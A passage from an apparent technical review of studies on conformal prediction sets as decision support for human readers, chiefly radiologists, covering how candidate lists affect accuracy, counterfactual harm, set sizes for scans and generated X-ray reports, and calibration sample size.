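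Spitzer's team suggested that a list discourages radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses. The last row of the table above offers some support for this. It covers ten photographs that people labelled correctly about half the time without help. The model's first answer was right for one of the ten, and its first ten answers included the right label for two. Yet people scored 11 points lower when shown ten answers than when shown one.

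The formula gives a rough idea of how much each display discouraged people from finding the answer themselves. If people chose the right label 70% of the time when they saw it, they would have found it themselves for about 38% of the photographs after a single wrong answer, but only about 20% after ten wrong answers. People's descriptions of their strategies fit this. In the single-answer group, 60% mentioned exploring the categories for a better match, compared with less than 30% in the other two groups that saw the model's output. Still, ten photographs are very few, and the model may have been unusually misleading on them.

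Babbar and colleagues found an even stronger effect in a second experiment, with 60 people and 15 photographs. For three of the photographs, the conformal sets contained only wrong labels. One showed a forest, and its set contained willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. Participants could give any answer, but 93% of their answers to these three photographs came from the set, so at most 7% could have been right.

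The other half of the participants saw no suggestions for these photographs, only a message that the model was unsure and did not want to mislead them. The overall scores imply that they got roughly 28% right. The wrong sets therefore made people much less accurate than they would have been without suggestions.

That message came from a system that Babbar and colleagues trained to leave a case to the human when the human was more likely to be right. Removing those cases from the calibration data also shortened the sets for the others. Accuracy across all 15 photographs was 76% with this system and 67% with ordinary sets. On the 12 photographs where both displays contained the right label, accuracy was 88% with the system and 81% with ordinary sets, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers had picked photographs where their system should do well, so the size of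 the benefit in ordinary use is unknown. But the results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who also concluded that withholding predictions may be better when an unfamiliar image produces a very large set.

### Making people choose from the set

The design that Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2022 requires people to choose a label from the set, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the software. If the set lacks the right label, their answer is certain to be wrong, so r is zero and team accuracy is c·s. The designers then look for the value of α that maximizes this product. Longer sets raise c, but the design assumes that they lower s.

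To estimate s, the researchers use records of how people confuse the labels when they work alone. In an invented example, radiologists looking at glioblastomas answer glioblastoma 60% of the time, metastasis 30% and lymphoma 10%. The estimate keeps only the labels in the set and assumes that people choose among them in the same proportions:

| Set shown for a glioblastoma | Estimated chance of the right answer |
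|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, metastasis, lymphoma | 60% |
| Glioblastoma, metastasis | 60/90 = 67% |
| Glioblastoma, lymphoma | 60/70 = 86% |
| Glioblastoma | 100% |

Removing a wrong label never lowers the estimate. The design is based on this assumption, that a smaller set is at least as easy to use as long as it contains the correct label. The last row also shows how much control the design takes from radiologists. When the set contains one label, the software has made the diagnosis and the radiologist can only confirm it. Straitouri and colleagues compare this with flight systems that restrict a pilot's choices in normal operation, and add that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances.

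The 2022 results came from simulated people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the design on 2,751 real people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. On average, people working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. The strict version required participants to choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and name a different category.

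People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of α. They also did better with smaller sets that contained the correct answer, except on very easy photographs, so the assumption held on average in this task. No experiment can directly check the stronger assumption that this holds for the same person on the same photograph, because someone who has answered with one set can't answer afresh with another.

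The stronger form is useful because it lets an algorithm learn from people's answers faster. If someone picks the right label from a set of five, the algorithm also counts a success for every smaller set that contains this label. It can therefore compare many thresholds without testing each one separately. The threshold it found gave better results than the one based on simulated people.

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, offer an explanation for the weaker results when people could choose labels outside the set. These people missed the right label when it was in the set more often than they found it when it was outside. But some of those misses would also have occurred if people had been required to choose from the set, because they could still have picked a wrong label from it. Explaining the difference would require knowing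 how often people chose a label outside a set that contained the right one.

The strict design probably would not work as well in radiology. Every photograph in the experiment belonged to one of 16 familiar categories, whereas a patient may have a disease that the model does not cover. Specialists would also be more likely to lose correct answers. The neuroradiologists in the brain tumour study identified some tumours that were missing from Claude's list, and a strict display would have ruled those answers out.

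Some evidence about free choice among medical experts comes from a 2021 study by Levy and colleagues, cited by Straitouri and colleagues, in which experts matched terms in clinical notes to entries in a large medical vocabulary. Levy and colleagues concluded that recommending several options may produce better overall accuracy than recommending one. They also noted that good results depend on the expert knowing when to look beyond the recommendations, a judgement the strict design is meant to make unnecessary.

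### Harm to people who would have been right alone

A strict display can raise average accuracy and still force a wrong answer on someone who would have been right without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), calls this counterfactual harm.

Under the stronger form of the assumption, a set that contains the right label never makes anyone do worse. Harm then occurs only when the set omits the right label and the person would have given it unaided. If designers have people's unaided answers to the calibration cases, they can estimate how often this will happen before anyone uses the system. Suppose the sets omit the right diagnosis for 50 of 1,000 patients, and radiologists working alone would have diagnosed 20 of those 50 correctly. The rate of harm is 2%, even if the system corrects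 many more errors in the other 950 patients.

The designers can also put a limit on the harm. They choose a threshold for which

**(harmed calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit**

With 99 calibration cases, the threshold may harm at most four of them if the limit is 5%, and none if it is 1%. Like coverage, the limit applies to the average over similar cases.

The researchers tried this on the noisy photographs. Every threshold caused some harm, except one that displayed all 16 categories and so gave no help. When they limited harm to 1%, the thresholds with the highest accuracy exceeded the limit. Designers therefore have to decide how many errors a system must correct to justify each one it causes.

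If the assumption holds only on average, the calculation gives only a lower and an upper bound on the harm, and Straitouri and colleagues found that these are often far apart. They also counted all wrong answers as equally harmful. In radiology, confusing two benign tumours may change nothing for the patient, but mistaking a cancer for a benign tumour can delay treatment.

Letting people ignore the suggestions does not eliminate the problem, since most participants in the forest example did not ignore the five they were shown. The same 2024 paper cites a 2021 study by Jain and colleagues in which physicians and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases with a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. That figure does not show how many patients received a wrong diagnosis from a clinician who would have been right without the tool.

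### The best set for a human reader

Conformal prediction adds labels to the set in the order the model ranks them. De Toni and colleagues show that this order can be wrong for the person choosing among them. In their example, adapted here to diseases, a patient has a 40% chance of having disease A, a 35% chance of B and a 25% chance of C. The reader never confuses B with C, but often mistakes either one for A. When the patient has A, the reader is equally likely to name any of the three.

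If the reader must choose from the set, these are the chances of a right diagnosis:

| Set | Chance of a right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

When the set contains only B and C, the reader is always right if the patient has either disease, which gives an accuracy of 35% + 25% = 60%. Conformal prediction could never produce this set, because it includes A before the other two. The best accuracy possible with a conformal set is 49%.

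The set with the highest accuracy omits the most likely disease, and every patient with A would be misdiagnosed. Few hospitals would accept that, so the example is as much a warning about maximising average accuracy as an argument against conformal sets.

De Toni and colleagues also proved that finding the best set, or even one guaranteed to come close, is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case as the number of labels grows. They therefore built sets with a shortcut, repeatedly adding the label that most improved the reader's estimated accuracy. On the noisiest photographs, simulated readers scored 60.3% alone, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the new sets. On the least noisy, both kinds of set gave 95.7%. This comparison favours the shortcut because the simulated readers behaved exactly as it assumed, and real people's choices would be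 harder to predict.

In another simulation, the new sets were longer on average than the conformal ones but still led to more correct answers. They were two to three times less likely to include both the true label and the one that readers most often confused with it. This suggests that the difficulty of a set depends on more than the number of labels. A radiologist might find it harder to choose between glioblastoma and metastasis, which can look alike on a scan, than among four diseases that look different. But if the set left out the look-alike to make the choice easier, it would omit the alternative that the radiologist most needs to rule out.

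## Building candidate sets for radiology images and reports

In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, laypeople did better at sorting photographs and short texts when they had conformal sets. A radiologist would need sets that are short enough to read and that contain the right answer as often as promised, in hard cases as well as easy ones. Researchers have tested both properties on scans, tissue samples and written reports.

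The studies in this section have mostly not tested the readers. No reader study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared conformal sets with a single answer among radiologists. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the field lacks a clear account of how the sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. In the formula for team accuracy, these studies measure c but not s or r.

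### How short the sets can be

More accurate image models tend to produce smaller sets, according to *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026). If the model is accurate enough, the sets shrink to single answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah, 2026) built sets for 17,778 CT images, each showing one of 11 organs. The model's first answer was right for 93.2% of the images, which already exceeded the 90% coverage target. The standard method gave more than one label for only ten images, and four of those sets lacked the right organ.

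Octadion and colleagues then tuned the method to keep coverage close to the target for sets of every size. Coverage was at least 94% for both short and long sets. The method now gave several labels for 7% of the images, and the average was 1.09 labels per image. A radiologist could easily read sets this short. But naming an organ is much easier than diagnosing a disease, and the original images were only 28 pixels wide.

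Sets were longer for a harder task, grading narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI as normal, mild, moderate or severe. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026) used software that does this grading, with 1,689 gradings from 340 patients. Three common methods met the 90% coverage target overall but fell short for moderate narrowing. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a similar gap for low-resolution chest X-rays, where the standard method's coverage was 90.0% overall but 84.2% for one of the two classes.

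Cina and colleagues closed the gap by setting a separate threshold for each grade. The sets then contained 2.42 of the four grades on average, so a typical set ruled out only one or two. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the average to 1.93.

Separate thresholds also require calibration cases for every label. Under the usual rule for choosing a threshold, a 90% target needs at least nine cases of each disease, and a 95% target needs at least 19. With fewer, the method has to include that disease in every patient's list. Hospitals will often have too few cases of rare diseases, for which a list might be most useful.

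### A limit on missed lung nodules

A scan can contain several lung nodules, so a guarantee that the display contains "the right answer" doesn't fit software that marks them. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, instead used a version of conformal prediction that limits the average share of a scan's nodules that the software fails to mark.

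The designers take n calibration scans on which radiologists have marked the nodules. For each possible threshold, they calculate the share of nodules missed in each scan and average these shares. They then choose the highest threshold for which

**(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit**

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the software misses every nodule in the next scan. With 49 calibration scans and a limit of 10%, the average share missed can be at most 8.2%.

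The average detection rate per scan gives every scan equal weight, however many nodules it contains. If the software finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another, it has found 83% of the nodules, but its average per scan is 70%. Developers who look only at the overall percentage can overlook poor results in patients with few nodules.

Hulsman and colleagues tested existing software trained on nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. The table compares the software's standard threshold with one chosen to miss, on average, at most 10% of the nodules in each scan.

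| Radiologists who had to mark a nodule for it to count | Standard threshold: nodules found | False marks per scan | Chosen threshold: nodules found | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 71.3% | 1.7 | 90.7% | 118.4 |
| At least 2 | 83.4% | 2.1 | 90.7% | 14.2 |
| At least 3 | 90.3% | 1.7 | 91.4% | 2.3 |
| All 4 | 90.6% | 2.0 | 91.4% | 2.8 |

For nodules marked by at least three radiologists, the guarantee held with 2.25 false marks per scan, within the 1 to 4 typical of software in clinical use. When nodules marked by just one radiologist also counted, the guarantee still held, but the software made about 118 false marks per scan, too many for any radiologist to use the display. The software gave the less obvious nodules low scores, so the threshold had to be low enough to include them, and this also let in a lot of normal tissue.

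The method can't determine which definition of a nodule is right. The full collection of scans contains 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked, but all four marked only 928 of them. When only one radiologist marked a lesion, that radiologist may have been mistaken, or the other three may have missed a nodule.

Every test scan contained at least one nodule, so the study did not measure false marks in healthy people. Hulsman and colleagues also acknowledge that their threshold usually differs little from one that developers would choose from a free-response ROC curve. The method therefore gives the hospital a clear statement about missed nodules but leaves the marks much the same.

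### Ten candidate reports for one X-ray

AI models can also write the whole report. A set then consists of several candidate reports and covers the case if at least one is acceptable. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (November 2026) tested such sets in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. They used MedGemma, a medical model from Google, to write ten reports for each chest X-ray study.

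Two radiologists checked 970 of these reports, from 97 studies, against the images. For each of 12 kinds of finding, they recorded whether it was relevant and whether the report described it correctly. A report was acceptable if it described every relevant finding correctly, and 39.4% of the generated reports passed. The radiologists applied the same rule to the 97 original hospital reports, and 67 passed.

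With a 70% coverage target, Conformal Language Modeling showed an average of 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten reports, depending on the version, and reached 75% to 76% coverage. Another method, SCOPE-Gen, showed about five and reached 67% to 68%. With only 97 studies, SCOPE-Gen's small shortfall from the target could easily be due to chance.

In one version of SCOPE-Gen, the average set sizes were whole numbers, which implies that every patient got the same number of reports. Those sets can't indicate how unsure the model is, but they show how coverage grows as the list gets longer. The table also includes a run of Conformal Language Modeling that showed all ten reports. The table's last column gives the coverage expected if each report independently had a 39.4% chance of being acceptable.

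| Reports shown | Studies with at least one acceptable report | Expected if reports were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% |
| 3 | 60% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 92% |
| 7 | 71% | 97% |
| 10 | 77% | 99% |

The ten reports generated for each X-ray evidently tended to be right or wrong together. For 23% of the studies, none of the ten was acceptable, so no method of choosing among them could have reached 80% coverage. Additional reports from the same model add much less than second opinions from independent readers would.

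Five reports also take far longer to read than five disease names, and a radiologist might have to compare paragraphs that differ in a single finding. But a radiologist can correct a report with one error, so a single imperfect report may be more useful than this all-or-nothing score suggests. Kontogeorgis and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use a single report or a set of five.

### What counts as an acceptable report

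The guarantee applies only to the definition of "acceptable" used in calibration. Radiologists' judgements are expensive, so designers often use a computer program instead. Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated the sets above on 196 other studies with CheXbert, which extracts findings from the text of a report. They counted a generated report as acceptable if its positive findings overlapped enough with those in the original report. They measured overlap with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and set the cut-off at 0.4.

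Across the 97 studies, CheXbert's scores did not correlate significantly with the radiologists' judgements (correlation −0.13). Kontogeorgis and colleagues give two reasons. CheXbert treats the original report as the truth, so a generated report loses points for correctly mentioning something the original left out. It also counts all errors equally, so failing to mention a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung, which can be an emergency) lowers the score as much as inventing a minor change in a bone. GREEN, a measure designed to identify clinically significant errors, did much better, with a correlation of 0.70.

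Coverage still came close to the target, but probably only because about as many studies had an acceptable report under one definition as under the other. Using the same X-rays and reports throughout, the researchers raised the CheXbert cut-off to 0.5, and SCOPE-Gen's sets grew to between six and seven reports. At 0.6, neither method could produce sets for the 70% target.

Calibrating on the radiologists' own judgements avoided this mismatch but required longer sets. The researchers repeatedly split the 97 studies at random, using 77 for calibration and 20 for testing. The more dependable version of SCOPE-Gen included an average of 8.6 of the ten reports in each set and reached 73% coverage. Conformal Language Modeling failed to produce usable sets in at least 94 of 100 splits.

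These results come from one model and one collection of X-rays, and the 97 studies were those the radiologists finished in the time available. A better model would write more acceptable reports and need shorter sets.

### Sets and the range of expert opinion

Radiologists who see "glioblastoma or metastasis" may assume that an expert would find both diagnoses reasonable. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on images of cells from cervical smears in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*. Four experts labelled each of 438 images as normal, a low-grade abnormality, a high-grade abnormality or an artefact, and they often disagreed.

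With a 95% coverage target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the model and method. But they matched the full range of labels given by the experts for only about a third of the images. One combination of model and method reached 97% coverage with an average of 2.5 of the four possible labels per set, but matched the experts' labels for only 18% of the images. On average, 37% of the labels in its sets were ones no expert had chosen.

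The sets matched the experts' labels better in length than in content. For 58% to 93% of the images, the number of labels in the set equalled the number of different labels the experts had used, but many of these sets contained the wrong labels.

The test was harsh in one respect, because the method's guarantee covers only the kind of label used in calibration, which here was a majority label. An expert who disagrees with three others may also be wrong. Still, the result means that hospitals shouldn't present every label in a set as a serious possibility.

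Hagos and colleagues also tested the three models on images of bone marrow cells, for which every cervical label is wrong. Only one model produced larger sets. The other two would have misled a doctor who took a small set as a sign of confidence.

### Small calibration samples

A small calibration sample can leave coverage well below the target, even on familiar images. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual guarantee encourages hospitals to overlook this, because it holds for samples of any size. But it holds only on average across calibration samples, and a hospital would typically calibrate once and use the same threshold for all its patients.

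Calibrating on too few images can leave coverage below its target. In a demonstration with microscope images of colon tissue and a 90% target, 19% of the calibrations on ten images gave coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images.

With ten images, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% whenever all ten come from the lowest 85% of possible scores. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Average coverage is still 91% because other samples produce thresholds that are too high.

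Larger samples largely solve this problem where they are available. Kladny and colleagues also describe a stricter guarantee that applies to the particular sample a hospital has used, but it is informative only with very large samples. The studies of lung nodules and X-ray reports used fewer than 100 cases for calibration in some tests. A hospital that wanted separate thresholds for each disease or scanner would have to divide its cases further.

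### When the first answer is wrong

The most favourable result of 2026 comes from *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026), which used microscope slides and gene activity from patients with breast or lung cancer. When the model's first answer was wrong, the candidate set still contained the right label in 79.7% of cases.

| Task | Possible labels | Average labels in a set | First answer right | Right label kept when the first answer was wrong |
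|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer: level of one type of DNA loss | 3 | 1.99 | 59.6% | 75.7% |
| Breast cancer: subtype | 4 | 2.00 | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| Lung cancer: biopsy site | 3 | 2.55 | 45.6% | 87.3% |
| Lung cancer: tumour site | 3 | 2.51 | 44.4% | 84.8% |

The percentages in the last column follow almost entirely from the 90% coverage target. If a is the accuracy of the first answer and the set always includes that answer, then

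**share of errors in which the right label is kept = (c − a) / (1 − a)**

For breast cancer subtype, coverage was 90.2%, which gives (0.902 − 0.641) / 0.359, or about 73%. Any method with the same coverage would have included the right label just as often, even if its sets were much longer. On the CT organ images, where the first answer alone met the target, the same formula gives almost zero for the standard method and 37% for the tuned version. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for eye disease, points out that coverage near the target does not establish that sets are clinically useful.

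The length of the sets therefore matters more than the 79.7%. The lung tasks had three labels (upper lobe, lower lobe and unspecified), and the average set contained at least 2.5 of them. When the model's first answer was wrong, adding random labels to reach that length would have included the correct one roughly three quarters of the time. The result for breast cancer subtype is more impressive, because random additions would have included the correct label in only about a third of the errors. Both estimates are rough, since sets are probably longer than average when the model is wrong.

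Hu and colleagues describe a patient whose tumour the model classified as HER2-low, a subtype that can make patients eligible for a particular drug. The tumour was in fact HER2-negative. The candidate set contained both subtypes and a third, which would have given a doctor reason to check before choosing a treatment. But the model had given HER2-low a probability of 36.8% and HER2-negative 36.4%. Showing those percentages would have conveyed the same doubt and also shown that the two subtypes were practically tied.
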